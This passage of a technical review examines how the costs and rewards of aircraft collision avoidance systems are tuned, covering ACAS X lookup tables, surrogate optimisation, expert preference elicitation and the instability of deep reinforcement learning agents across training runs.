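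Another line of work tries to avoid weights. A lexicographic method ranks the objectives by priority and considers a lower one only where it does not conflict with a higher one. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) compares such a method with a weighted sum. The best weight depended on the step size. A weight of 1 was best at a step size of 8, but with the same weight, success fell to 55.6% at a step size of 32. The lexicographic method worked with one setting throughout. Its average success was not significantly higher, but it was less sensitive and more repeatable.

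Designers could not use a strict ordering for collision avoidance without modifying it. If preventing NMACs always came first, the system would alert whenever p was greater than q, however small the difference. This is the same as setting c to zero, which again produces the policy that alerts all the time. Designers would have to add a tolerance, a level of risk too small to justify a manoeuvre, and choosing that tolerance is the same decision as choosing cT.

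## The ACAS X lookup table: tuning the costs of a computed policy

ACAS X adds up the costs of collisions, alerts and reversals, so its designers also have to decide how much risk justifies a manoeuvre. The problem is small enough for a computer to solve almost exactly, so they don't have to worry about learning errors, unlike the designers of a deep reinforcement learning system. The resulting policy is a table of numbers.

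### Computing the table

The designers supply a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and pilots respond, along with a list of costs. They divide each continuous variable, such as relative altitude, into a grid. The computer then finds the value of every action at every grid point by value iteration, which repeats one update until the numbers stop changing. Cone and colleagues give the update as

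Vᵢ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) ]

V(s) is the best total reward obtainable from state s, and it starts at zero everywhere. The sum runs over all possible next states s′. There is no discount factor, which does no harm here because every encounter soon ends. Once V has settled, the Q-values follow from

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

and the policy takes the action with the largest Q-value, which is also the one with the lowest expected cost.

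One of the variables is the time left until a potential collision, so the computer can work backwards from that moment. This lets it account for more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe without listing them. Suppose an NMAC has a cost of 1 and an alert has a cost of 0.01. In a hypothetical state one step before the potential collision, the probability of an NMAC is 0.10 without an alert and 0.02 with a climb alert. The Q-values are then −0.10 for no alert and −0.03 for the climb alert, which includes the alert cost. The climb alert is the best action, so the computer uses −0.03 as the state's value when it moves back another step. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the calculation took about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

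In flight, the system keeps a set of weighted estimates of the current state. Every second it looks up the action values for each estimate, averages them by weight and picks the best action. Lepird (2015) acknowledges in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* that this shortcut can give suboptimal policies in some problems, but earlier work found it effective for ACAS X.

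Each added variable multiplies the size of the table, so the versions of ACAS X that can command turns use one table for climbing and descending and another for turning left and right. Two tables of 10 million states each have 20 million states in total, but a joint table could need up to 100 trillion. Cone and colleagues estimate that a joint table for three-dimensional collision avoidance would take up terabytes. But neither of the separate tables can be used to compare a turn with a climb.

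The table depends on the model as well as the costs. Kochenderfer and colleagues show a simplified policy that never alerts in the last five seconds before a potential collision, because its model assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. If the model allows faster responses, the policy also alerts later. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer when real pilots don't respond as assumed. The full ACAS X model therefore covers a wide range of response delays.

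### Setting the costs by hand

Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable*, describe how a team tuned the costs of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. The team set costs for NMACs and for starting, strengthening (ordering a faster climb or descent) and reversing an alert, and a small reward for ending one. They computed a table, simulated it, compared the results with TCAS and ranked the faults. They then worked out which costs were responsible, changed them and computed a new table. They did this nine times in 15 months. The last revision of TCAS made only a few changes but took nearly six years.

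The first table produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite. An infinite cost prohibits further reversals because no reduction in risk can outweigh it. The final version reversed about two-thirds less often than TCAS.

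The first three tables alerted less often than TCAS but issued more climb and descend advisories, which disrupt a flight most. The team raised the general alert cost and added a new cost that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Later tables replaced many of the climbs and descents with advisories to level off or limit vertical speed. Adjusting the original costs could not have directly expressed this preference for smaller changes, because none of them depended on how far an advisory departed from what the pilot was already doing.

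In millions of simulated encounters, the final table had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. It also alerted 59% less often according to the summary of results, or 50% less often according to one passage in the text. The team had required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every metric, but ACAS X strengthened its advisories 6% more often. Holland and colleagues explain that the system starts with the gentlest advisory that looks safe and strengthens it if necessary.

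The alert comparison is probably biased in favor of ACAS X. It comes mainly from recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters, all recorded because TCAS had alerted. The sample therefore includes encounters in which only TCAS would alert, but leaves out those in which only ACAS X would. The team also ran simulations of specific procedures, which should include some of the missing encounters.

### Surrogate optimisation

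Nine rounds of expert judgement can fix obvious faults, but they cover few of the possible combinations of costs. A computer could try more, but Lepird reports that evaluating one set of costs took 20 to 25 minutes on 512 computing nodes. At that rate, a genetic algorithm, which produces new candidates from the best of the previous generation, would need nearly three months for 50 generations of 100 candidates.

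Surrogate optimisation reduces the number of trials by fitting a quick-to-evaluate statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next trial. The method has four steps, which Smith (2013) describes in full in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*.

**1. Smith chose 40 starting points by Latin hypercube sampling.** A grid with ten values for each of five parameters would have needed 100,000 trials. Latin hypercube sampling divides each parameter's range into 40 slices and puts one point in each, so even a small sample covers the full range of every parameter. Smith also optimised the arrangement to spread the points out well.

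**2. Fit a Gaussian process.** Each trial yields a score, and lower is better. A Gaussian process treats the scores as correlated random quantities, with similar settings likely to have similar scores. In Smith's version, known as Kriging, the correlation between the scores at settings x and x′ is

exp( −Σⱼ θⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|^pⱼ )

where j runs over the parameters. θⱼ controls how quickly the correlation fades as parameter j changes, and pⱼ controls how smooth the fitted surface is. The program chooses the values that make the observed scores most likely. It can then predict the score ŷ at an untested setting x, with a variance ŝ² that measures its uncertainty:

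ŷ(x) = μ + ψᵀΨ⁻¹(y − μ)

ŝ²(x) = σ²(1 − ψᵀΨ⁻¹ψ)

Here y is the list of observed scores, and μ and σ² are the fitted mean and variance. Ψ contains the correlations between tested settings, and ψ contains the correlations between x and each tested setting. Near a tested setting, the prediction approaches the observed score and the uncertainty approaches zero. Far from all tested settings, the prediction approaches μ.

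**3. Calculate the expected improvement.** The next trial should be at a setting that looks good or one about which little is known. Expected improvement combines these aims by averaging the amount by which a setting might beat the best score so far, y_min, counting a worse score as zero:

EI(x) = (y_min − ŷ) N(z) + ŝ n(z), with z = (y_min − ŷ) / ŝ

N(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and n(z) is its density at z. Suppose the best score is 0.0080. A setting with a predicted score of 0.0079 and an uncertainty of 0.0001 will probably beat it, but only slightly, so its expected improvement is about 0.0001. A setting with a predicted score of 0.0090 and an uncertainty of 0.0020 will probably be worse, but its expected improvement is about 0.0004, so the program tries it first.

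4. The program simulates the setting with the highest expected improvement, adds the result to the data and refits the model. Smith did this 80 times, for 120 trials in total.

### Tuning for parallel runways

Smith applied the method to approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, using ACAS Xo, the version for special operations. TCAS alerts so often on these approaches that pilots commonly switch off its resolution advisories. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that the general-purpose ACAS X logic at that stage issued 38% more advisories than TCAS on parallel approaches.

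The logic had 46 design parameters. Smith picked eight that seemed relevant, measured how strongly each affected the results, and kept five. Of those five, only the alert cost is strictly a cost. Two others set the size of the zone that counts as an NMAC in the table, and so determine when the collision cost applies.

Each trial used 100,000 simulated encounters between aircraft approaching runways 3,000 feet apart. Smith built these by pairing recorded approach tracks and choosing tracks with large deviations up to 1,000 times as often as ordinary ones. The blunders included joining the approach at the wrong altitude, lining up with the wrong runway and breaking out towards the other aircraft, each at a rate of one per hundred approaches. With no collision avoidance system, 1,429 of the encounters ended in an NMAC. The score for each trial was

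0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × nuisance alert rate

where the nuisance alert rate is the share of encounters with an alert among those that would not have ended in an NMAC anyway.

The best setting was the 103rd tried. To see what each change contributed, Smith put the five parameters back to their ACAS Xa values one at a time:

| Parameter | Change from ACAS Xa | NMACs if restored | Nuisance alert rate if restored |
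|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an alert | +50% | 2 | 20.5% |
| Seconds of alerting allowed once aircraft are horizontally close | +67% | 10 | 10.7% |
| Horizontal size of the NMAC zone | −72% | 0 | 51.6% |
| Vertical size of the NMAC zone | −10% | 2 | 24.1% |
| Range at which slow-closure logic applies | −33% | 0 | 70.9% |
| None restored (tuned logic) | | 2 | 12.9% |

The alert cost matters, but two other parameters affect nuisance alerts much more. In the tuned logic, the zone that incurs the collision cost measures 278 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically, while the simulator still counts NMACs at 500 feet and 100 feet. The collision term in the reward is therefore also a tuned proxy for the event designers want to prevent.

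Smith then tested the tuned logic on two sets of artificial encounters that the search had not used:

| Encounter set | NMACs with no system | NMACs, TCAS | NMACs, tuned ACAS Xo | Nuisance alerts, TCAS | Nuisance alerts, tuned ACAS Xo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tracks, used for tuning | 1,429 | 7 | 2 | 35.8% | 12.9% |
| Artificial, with frequent blunders | 877 | 2 | 1 | 13.3% | 2.2% |
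| Artificial, without those blunders | 156 | 17 | 3 | 18.1% | 4.2% |

The reduction in nuisance alerts is large in all three sets, so it is unlikely to be specific to the tuning data. The evidence on safety is weaker, because a difference between one NMAC and two means little and only the last set shows a clear advantage on encounters that the search had not used. Smith also calculated how late a system could alert in the worst geometries and still prevent an NMAC. When the other aircraft turned towards the ownship at 3 degrees per second, the tuned logic alerted after 10 seconds, one second too late, and the aircraft passed 63 feet apart vertically.

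Like reward parameters, the weights of 0.95 and 0.05 imply a trade-off between safety and nuisance. With 1,429 potential NMACs and 98,571 other encounters, one NMAC counts as much as about 1,300 nuisance alerts. If only half as many encounters had led to an NMAC, each one would have counted as much as about 2,600 alerts. Reusing these weights with different traffic therefore changes the trade-off.

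Smith chose the weights by repeating the search with five other pairs and judging the results. Weights of 0.975 and 0.025 produced a setting with one NMAC and a nuisance alert rate of 17.0%, which Smith considered too many alerts for one fewer NMAC. Weights of 0.80 and 0.20 produced eight NMACs and a nuisance alert rate of 10.3%.

The results are too noisy to support such fine distinctions. The same combination of settings had one NMAC in the main search and three in the search with weights of 0.975 and 0.025, perhaps because the simulator adds random sensor errors. The Gaussian process treats every score as exact, so it fits this noise as a real effect of the parameters.

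It also assumes that scores vary smoothly, which isn't always true. All seven follow-up trials in the main search that set the vertical size of the NMAC zone to zero let through between 29% and 54% of the NMACs, while trials with a size of 4 or 5 feet let through less than 0.3%. Very different settings can also perform almost equally well. The winner had an alert cost of 0.0038 and a vertical size of 90 feet, but a setting with 0.0050 and 5 feet also let through two NMACs, with a nuisance alert rate of 13.0%. The search found a good policy, but it gives a reviewer little reason to prefer one of these alert costs to the other.

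### Eliciting experts' preferences

Two years later, Lepird proposed inferring the weights from experts' preferences between designs. Experts struggle to say how many nuisance alerts are as bad as one NMAC, but they can say which of two designs they prefer after seeing simulated results. Lepird's algorithm starts with the designers' guess at the weights, expressed as a probability distribution, and updates it after each answer. It then picks the next pair of designs to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. In tests with a simulated expert who sometimes answered inconsistently, it recovered the true weights more accurately than three alternative methods.

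A guess can be far from an expert's preferences, as a small trial with two metrics showed. The initial weights were 0.99 for the NMAC rate and 0.01 for the alert rate. After the expert compared some of the resulting policies, the weights were 0.508 and 0.492. The weights apply to scores that Lepird rescaled against a target for each metric, so they do not mean that the expert valued an NMAC and an alert equally.

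The full application tuned eight ACAS X penalties against twelve metrics and took several months. Partway through, Lepird showed five of the best policies to the FAA, its European counterparts, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations, and used their preferences to reset the weights. These groups had asked for improvements in three metrics, and all three improved by 3% to 8% when the search resumed. The two metrics they were willing to sacrifice hardly changed.

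This is weak evidence for the new weights, because the search might have found better policies with the old weights too, and Lepird acknowledges that no comparison was run. The largest reported gain, a fall of about 90%, was in a metric whose weight had been halved, which also suggests that the weights don't explain all of the improvement.

Lepird left out the names of the twelve metrics to avoid "putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial". Outsiders can therefore see that the experts' preferences changed the weights, but not which metrics were traded off against each other. A certification authority would need to know these trade-offs, because in making them people decide how much risk is acceptable.

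### Inspecting the table

The same model, grid and costs always give the same table, so a reviewer can recompute it and check that it matches the one submitted. Tuning is less repeatable because the simulations and the search both involve chance, but certification concerns the resulting table. Kochenderfer and colleagues add that a standards body can certify the table and give it to every manufacturer, and that an update replaces the numbers in the table without changing any code.

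The table has millions of entries, too many to read one by one, but engineers can plot slices of it. A typical plot shows the advisory for each relative altitude and time to closest approach, with the aircraft's speeds held fixed. In one plot, Kochenderfer and colleagues found a notch where the system delays its alert when two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. TCAS has no such delay, and the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The delay turned out to be sensible, because after a few seconds it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher, and the system can avoid an advisory that might need reversing.

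The same delay later caused a fault in the traffic advisories, which alert pilots to look for another aircraft. ACAS X decides when to issue them using the action values already in the table. The original rule allowed a traffic advisory only when the value of staying silent was low and close to the value of the best alternative. This worked in an earlier version, but later changes to the resolution advisory logic altered the values. Lepird tuned the rule's thresholds and found that no setting could match TCAS. If ACAS X had issued as many traffic advisories as TCAS, it would have issued about three times as many surprise resolution advisories, which are those without a traffic advisory at least six seconds earlier.

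A plot showed that when the aircraft were at the same altitude, staying silent had a low value, but every manoeuvre had a much lower one because it was too early to choose a direction. The rule therefore gave no warning, even though a resolution advisory was only seconds away. Lepird changed the "and" in the rule to "or" and tuned the thresholds again. ACAS X then issued 1,056 traffic advisories in the test encounters, compared with 1,224 for TCAS, and both systems had 13 surprise advisories.

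More tuning would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the rule, not its thresholds. Lepird could find the fault because the action values were available to plot. The case also shows that checking the table alone is not enough, since other parts of the system use its values and a change that improves one function can break another.

ACAS Xa has since gone from these experiments to an international standard, but most airliners still fly with TCAS II.

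## The Lincoln Laboratory experiment: tuning the rewards of a deep reinforcement learning agent

The versions of ACAS X that can order turns keep separate tables for climbs and turns because a joint table would be too large. A neural network avoids this problem because its size does not depend on the number of grid points. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US government-funded research centre that helped develop ACAS X, therefore tried to train one network to choose climbs and turns together. They then tuned its reward parameters with a surrogate optimiser, as Smith had done for the ACAS Xo table, but here each trial produced a policy that depended partly on chance.

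### One network for climbs and turns

In the MIT master's thesis *Airborne collision avoidance with three-dimensional policy*, Corteguera (2020) began with a joint table. To make it small enough to compute, Corteguera limited the values some variables could take and built many small tables, then evaluated each on its own part of a large set of encounters. Together the small tables performed about as well as ACAS X, using a simpler model of the encounter. This suggests that planning climbs and turns together is worthwhile, though it doesn't show that a joint policy is better than two separate ones.

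Corteguera then trained a network by deep reinforcement learning and reported that it consistently learned successful policies. The network still performed worse than the table. Cone and colleagues, including Corteguera's thesis supervisor, Michael Owen, took up the problem two years later. They thought better reward parameters might close the gap.

Their network takes 25 numbers describing the encounter, passes them through seven hidden layers of 512 nodes each, and outputs nine Q-values, one for each combined action, which pairs a vertical choice with a horizontal one. A fully connected network of this shape has about 1.6 million weights and fits in about 6 megabytes. For comparison, Perotto, in *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (2024), counts 472 million states in the standard ACAS Xu table for turns alone, with five Q-values for each state.

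### Double Q-learning

The ordinary deep Q-network tends to overestimate Q-values. Its training target contains the largest estimated Q-value in the next state, and the largest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. If nine actions are equally good and the network's estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest estimate will be about 0.015 too high on average. This bias matters in collision avoidance because nearly all rewards are penalties, so an estimate that is too high understates the danger or the nuisance ahead.

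A uniform bias would not change which action looks best, but this bias is larger in states where several actions have similar values and the network's estimates of them are uncertain. Actions that lead to such states therefore look better than they are.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one network to choose the next action and another to value it. In its usual form, training minimises

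L(θ) = E[ ( r + γ Q(s′, a*; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )² ], where a* = argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ)

Here θ denotes the weights being trained and θ⁻ an older copy of them, which the program updates periodically. The current network selects the action a* with the highest estimated value in the next state, and the older copy estimates that action's value. If the current network selects an action because it overestimates the action's value, the older copy may not make the same error. Some overestimation bias remains because the two copies are related.

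This method improves the estimates but does not determine which penalties to use. Cone and colleagues fixed the NMAC penalty at −1 and used the optimiser to set the other three, for alerting, reversing and ceasing an alert. Fixing one penalty does not limit the policies they could find, since only the ratios between penalties affect which policy is best.

### Scoring a trained agent

The optimiser needs a single number for each trained agent. Cone and colleagues measured the agent's rates of NMACs, alerts and reversals in simulation and divided each by a target taken from ACAS Xu. They converted each ratio R into a score

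S = R²/2 − 1/2

and added the three scores with weights of 0.05 for NMACs, 0.80 for alerts and 0.15 for reversals. Lower totals are better. An agent that exactly matches ACAS Xu on all three measures scores zero.

Because R is squared, the penalty for missing a target by a wide margin is far larger than the possible gain from beating it. The table shows how much each measure would add to the total at different ratios.

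| Rate compared with ACAS Xu target | S | NMACs (× 0.05) | Alerts (× 0.80) | Reversals (× 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None at all | −0.5 | −0.025 | −0.40 | −0.075 |
| Half | −0.375 | −0.019 | −0.30 | −0.056 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double | 1.5 | 0.075 | 1.20 | 0.225 |
| Six times | 17.5 | 0.875 | 14.0 | 2.625 |

If an agent matched ACAS Xu and then doubled its NMAC rate, it would lose 0.075 points, which it could regain by alerting about 10% less often. If it instead eliminated every remaining NMAC, it would gain only 0.025 points, about as much as from alerting 3% less often.

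There is a plausible case for these weights, though they look strange for a safety system. Many of the trained agents alerted almost constantly, so the search needed a strong push towards fewer alerts. The training reward already penalises NMACs heavily. An agent's NMAC rate can also be several times the target, which makes the squared term large enough to matter even with a weight of 0.05.

### How the weights choose the winner

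The ranking of two of the trained agents depends on the weights. With the weights that Cone and colleagues used, the agent from iteration 46 of the search scores about 1.49, which is better than the agent from iteration 124. With weights of 0.50 for NMACs, 0.35 for alerts and 0.15 for reversals, iteration 124 would score better, at about 5.5 against about 9.7 for iteration 46.

The totals also reveal how often these agents failed. Moving 0.45 of the weight from alerts to NMACs raises iteration 46's total by 8.25, so

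0.45 × (S for NMACs − S for alerts) = 8.25

and the two scores differ by about 18.3. No score can be lower than −0.5, which narrows the possibilities further. For both totals to hold, iteration 46's NMAC rate must have been between 6.0 and 6.3 times the ACAS Xu target. NMACs therefore supplied more than half of its original total of 1.49, despite their small weight.

By a similar calculation, iteration 124's NMAC rate was at most 4.9 times the target, even if it never alerted or reversed. It was therefore the safer of the two, but it scored worse under the original weights because of its alerts and reversals.

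Neither choice of weights is simply correct. An operator whose drone alerts too often may switch the system off, and then it protects nobody. But the weights set how many extra NMACs are acceptable in return for fewer alerts, which is a judgement about safety. Cone and colleagues made that judgement when they set up the search, before the optimiser proposed any reward parameters. A certification authority that examined only the final penalties for alerts and reversals would miss it.

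The targets raise a similar issue. ACAS Xu is a sensible reference because its alert rate reflects years of consultation with pilots and regulators, but using it means that the score measures distance from an existing system rather than from an acceptable level of risk. If the ACAS Xu target for NMACs were half as large, every agent's ratio would double and its R² would quadruple, even though the agent's behavior had not changed.

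### Three training runs with the same rewards

At iteration 52, Cone and colleagues trained three agents with identical reward parameters. The agents alerted in 19%, 92% and 32% of encounters. The first and third might be usable, but the second is close to the policy that always alerts.

If, for illustration, the target alert rate were 30%, the alert term would add −0.24 to the total score for the first agent, 3.36 for the second and 0.06 for the third. The same reward parameters could therefore score very well or very badly, depending on which run the optimiser used.

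Averaging over several runs reduces the error slowly. The standard deviation of the three alert rates is about 0.39. If that is typical for this setting, bringing the standard error of the average down to 0.05 would take about 60 runs, each of which means training a new network. This estimate is rough because it is based on only three runs.

Cone and colleagues found that this noise drew the optimiser towards unstable regions, where training with similar or even identical rewards produced very different agents. For example, suppose that lower scores are better and that one reward setting reliably scores 1.5, while settings in another region score 0.5 a third of the time and 4 otherwise. The second region is worse on average, at about 2.8, but if the optimiser tries five settings there, the chance that at least one scores 0.5 is 87%. If one does, a surrogate model that treats every score as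 exact, as Smith's did, will predict good results around that setting, and the optimiser will run more trials nearby.

When the team saw that the search was going wrong, they overrode the optimiser with reward parameters picked by hand. Iteration 124, the agent that would have ranked first with more weight on NMACs, used the same rewards as one of these hand-picked points, iteration 96. Overriding the optimiser was probably the right decision, but it makes the result harder to reproduce, because another team would need to match the engineers' judgement as well as the algorithm.

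The instability also makes it hard to tell what any single reward parameter does. In Smith's study of parallel runways, resetting one parameter to its old value and rerunning the simulation gave a fair idea of its effect, apart from some simulation noise. Doing the same for a trained network would also change the random course of training. If the alert rate then moved from 19% to 32%, we couldn't tell whether the parameter was responsible, because runs with identical parameters had differed by more than that.

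### The tuned agent against ACAS Xu

In the final comparison, the tuned agent had an NMAC rate of 0.0024, compared with 0.0062 for an agent trained with the untuned rewards and 0.00098 for ACAS Xu. Tuning cut NMACs by 61%, but the tuned agent still had about 2.4 times as many as ACAS Xu.

The comparison used the same encounters as the tuning, which favours the tuned agent. It also restored a lookahead step that the search had left out, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of iterations 46 and 124.

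Cone and colleagues conclude that a surrogate optimiser can make a deep reinforcement learning agent safer and more practical to operate. The tuned agent's improvement over the untuned one supports this, but some training runs were unstable, so there is some doubt about how much of the improvement came from the rewards and how much from a lucky run. The results do not support replacing ACAS Xu with the tuned agent.

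Part of the remaining gap may exist because NMACs, the events that matter most, are rare. If the program stores a million steps of experience and each encounter lasts 100 steps, the store holds 10,000 encounters. An agent with an NMAC rate of 0.0024 would contribute only about 24 NMACs to it. As the agent improves, it has fewer failures to learn from, unless engineers deliberately add dangerous encounters. Value iteration avoids this problem because it calculates the probability of an NMAC from the model at every grid point, however rarely an aircraft would reach that point.

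ACAS Xu's costs had also been through years of revision, and its designers could add new ones, as the ACAS Xa team did for large changes in vertical speed. The optimiser in this experiment could only adjust three existing penalties. Some of the gap could therefore be due to a reward function with too few terms, which tuning would not fix.

Two members of the team later reached a similar conclusion about neural networks in this field. In *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management*, Alvarez, Brittain and Young (2024) write that the FAA's research into compressed tables and three-dimensional neural networks did not achieve the balance of safety and alerting in the published standards, even with the same training environment and encounter models.

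### Proposals for several intruders

Researchers have kept working on learned collision avoidance partly because the ACAS Xu table was designed for one intruder at a time. Roux, Perotto and Picard (2025), in *Towards Scalable Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspaces with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with more. They placed two to eight aircraft around a circle 45 kilometres across, pointed them all at the centre and let each one use the ACAS Xu costs for turning. They ran 50,000 simulations for each number of aircraft and each of six ways of combining the costs of several intruders.

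There were no NMACs with two aircraft, but every method had some when there were more. The method in the official specification adds up the costs for all intruders and picks the action with the lowest sum. With more than three aircraft, it did worse than choosing turns at random. A simple priority rule, which lets only one aircraft of each pair turn, did best with three to five aircraft but got worse as more were added.

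This test is harsh because real traffic rarely converges on one point, and the simulated aircraft could not climb or descend, although the real ACAS Xu can order both. It still shows that a good policy for eight aircraft can't be made simply by adding up the optimal policy for two. Roux and colleagues propose training the aircraft together by deep reinforcement learning so that they learn to coordinate, but report no results for trained agents. Perotto's earlier paper was also a proposal without results.

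The two proposals have an author in common and start from the same system, yet their suggested rewards differ greatly:

| Event | Perotto | Roux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC or collision | −1 | −1 |
| Reversal | −0.01 | −0.0001 |
| Strengthening a manoeuvre | −0.009 | −0.0001 |
| Each step without a manoeuvre | +0.0001 | +0.00001 |

One NMAC is as bad as 100 reversals in the first set of values and 10,000 in the second. Perotto describes the first set as the standard ACAS Xu values, and Roux and colleagues call the second reference values. The Lincoln Laboratory results suggest that a factor of 100 in a penalty probably matters, and that either set may need tuning for a new learning algorithm.

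Learned policies have done better in comparisons with simpler methods. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) trained policies to keep small drones apart, a task that comes before last-minute collision avoidance. Compared with rule-based policies, the learned ones cut the average number of NMACs by 71.4% in one configuration of fleets and 43.3% in another. However, pairing a learned policy with a rule-based one completed slightly more missions than pairing two learned policies. Because the rules were hand-written, these results give little evidence of how a learned policy would compare with an optimised table. NASA has also built a framework for resolving conflicts between drones that uses double Q-learning, the same method as the Lincoln Laboratory agent.

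### Diverting an aircraft in trouble

Alvarez and colleagues applied deep reinforcement learning to contingency management, or deciding when an aircraft should give up its planned route and where it should go instead. They simulated air taxis that might run low on battery, meet strong winds or enter areas where they could lose control. At each step the agent could carry on, turn by a few degrees or return to the planned route.

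The better of two learned agents brought 95.2% of aircraft to a landing site, the other 91.6%, and a rule-based program 76.1%. With no intervention, 46.2% of aircraft reached one. Loss of control occurred in 0.07% of flights under the better agent and 21.8% of those under the rule-based program.

These figures leave out about 4.7% of the better agent's flights and about 2.1% of the rule-based program's. The only other ending Alvarez and colleagues list is running out of energy, so the better agent seems to have run out more than twice as often as the rule-based program, though it did much better overall.

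The reward function may help to explain this. It pays 1 for reaching the planned destination and 0.5 for reaching an alternative, and it charges 2 for running out of energy. Leaving aside the small penalties at each step and an extra penalty for endangering people on the ground, continuing is as good as a safe diversion when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 0.5

where p is the probability of reaching the destination. The solution is p ≈ 0.83. Under these rewards, an agent certain of a safe diversion should still carry on if the chance of running out of energy is less than about one in six. This is the same calculation that Knox and colleagues made for driving rewards. It can't prove that the reward caused the extra energy failures, because some aircraft started with very little charge and the rule-based program may have lost its aircraft in other ways first. But few passengers would accept the trade,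 and a reviewer could have found it before any training took place.

Alvarez and colleagues tuned the reward parameters by hand, one at a time. This keeps the search small but can miss good combinations when parameters interact. They also added new hazards and rewards in stages. After they introduced areas where aircraft could lose control, the agent began learning to avoid them, but it lost some of this skill as it shifted towards saving energy. Such loss of earlier learning is known as catastrophic forgetting. To make it less likely, the team increased the store of past experience from four to eight million steps. In total, the agents trained on more than 798 million simulated flights. Some of the resulting routes had unexpected shapes that might be unsuitable in real operations.

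The paper describes the learned agents as more consistent than the rule-based program because their results varied by less than 2% across 100 evaluations, while the program's varied by 6%. These percentages measure variation between simulated scenarios, with the trained agent held fixed. They don't show whether a second training run would have produced an equally good agent, which was the difficulty in the Lincoln Laboratory experiment.

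### Avoiding the ground

Turkish Aerospace has used deep reinforcement learning for an automatic system that takes over a jet trainer when it is about to hit the ground. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that receives the aircraft's state and a 16-by-16 grid of distances to the terrain ahead, and moves the ailerons and elevator. The reward prioritizes avoiding terrain and counts level flight only when the next ten seconds are clear.

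The penalty for hitting the ground is 250, equal to the maximum reward for perfect flying. The penalty is the same for pushing the nose down so hard that the aircraft exceeds a limit of −2 g, although in an emergency most pilots would rather exceed the limit than crash. The equal penalties may seldom matter, because an aircraft usually avoids the ground by pulling up, but they could matter just after the aircraft clears a ridge.

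The team kept the same reward structure throughout development and used an automatic optimiser only for the learning settings. It judged the result by simulation and by the opinions of company experts, who were highly satisfied. Expert review can catch strange behaviour that a score misses, as it did for ACAS Xa. But the paper gives no failure rate and does not compare training runs, so readers cannot tell whether this system has the same instability as the Lincoln Laboratory agent.

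### How common the instability is

Variation between training runs is a well-known problem in deep reinforcement learning. In an early demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained ten agents that differed only in their random seeds and divided them into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed significantly on a standard statistical test, as if the groups had been trained with different methods. The paper also criticised researchers for reporting only the best few of their runs.

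Averages can also hide occasional bad runs. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used 250 samples to plot the full spread of results for each setting of a deep Q-network. In a simulated moon landing, one setting usually did well but had a long tail of bad runs, which an experiment with three seeds would probably miss. If one run in ten is bad, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all be good, and a 35% chance that ten will.

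Newer methods have not removed the variation. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) repeated five training runs on a simulated racing task with identical configurations. The reward differed by as much as 47% between a run and its repeat. Unsafe behaviour can vary much more than overall performance. In four of the five pairs, the cost signal that measures it differed by more than a factor of two at some point in training.

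Agents can also earn similar rewards in different ways. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make a simulated cheetah run. Of three agents trained identically, one started with a small hop, one by walking, and one with a medium hop followed by a larger jump. Hussing and colleagues warn that such differences make reward design and safety validation unreliable, because an apparent improvement may be due to chance variation in training. In collision avoidance, two agents could have the same NMAC and alert rates but fail in different encounters.

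The number of training runs needed depends on the purpose. In *CRAX*, a set of test tasks for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and they chose to use ten. Ten runs are reasonable for comparing the average performance of learning algorithms, but less useful for certification, which concerns one frozen policy. The results of other runs do not show whether the submitted policy is safe, which takes sound evidence about that policy itself.

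For certification, then, variation between runs is mainly a problem for tuning and updates. Engineers can't tell whether a change to a reward parameter helped, and retraining the agent to fix one fault may introduce others.

### Tuning that allows for noise

An optimiser can allow for this noise by measuring it. Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, fit one Gaussian process to the average result of each setting and another to the variance between its training runs. Their optimiser then looks for the setting with the highest value of

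average − α × variance

where α sets how much the user dislikes variation. For a quantity like the alert rate, where lower is better, the optimiser would add the variance term instead. Iteration 52 in the Lincoln Laboratory search had an average alert rate of 0.48 and a variance of about 0.15. A setting that gave an alert rate of 0.50 every time would therefore be preferable for any α above about 0.15.

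The optimiser has to repeat each setting to estimate the variance, but repeating all of them equally would waste most of the computation on bad ones. Che and colleagues start with two runs of each setting. After each further run, they compare an optimistic estimate for the new setting with a pessimistic estimate for the best setting so far. They abandon the new setting if its optimistic estimate is no better, and otherwise continue, up to 20 runs.

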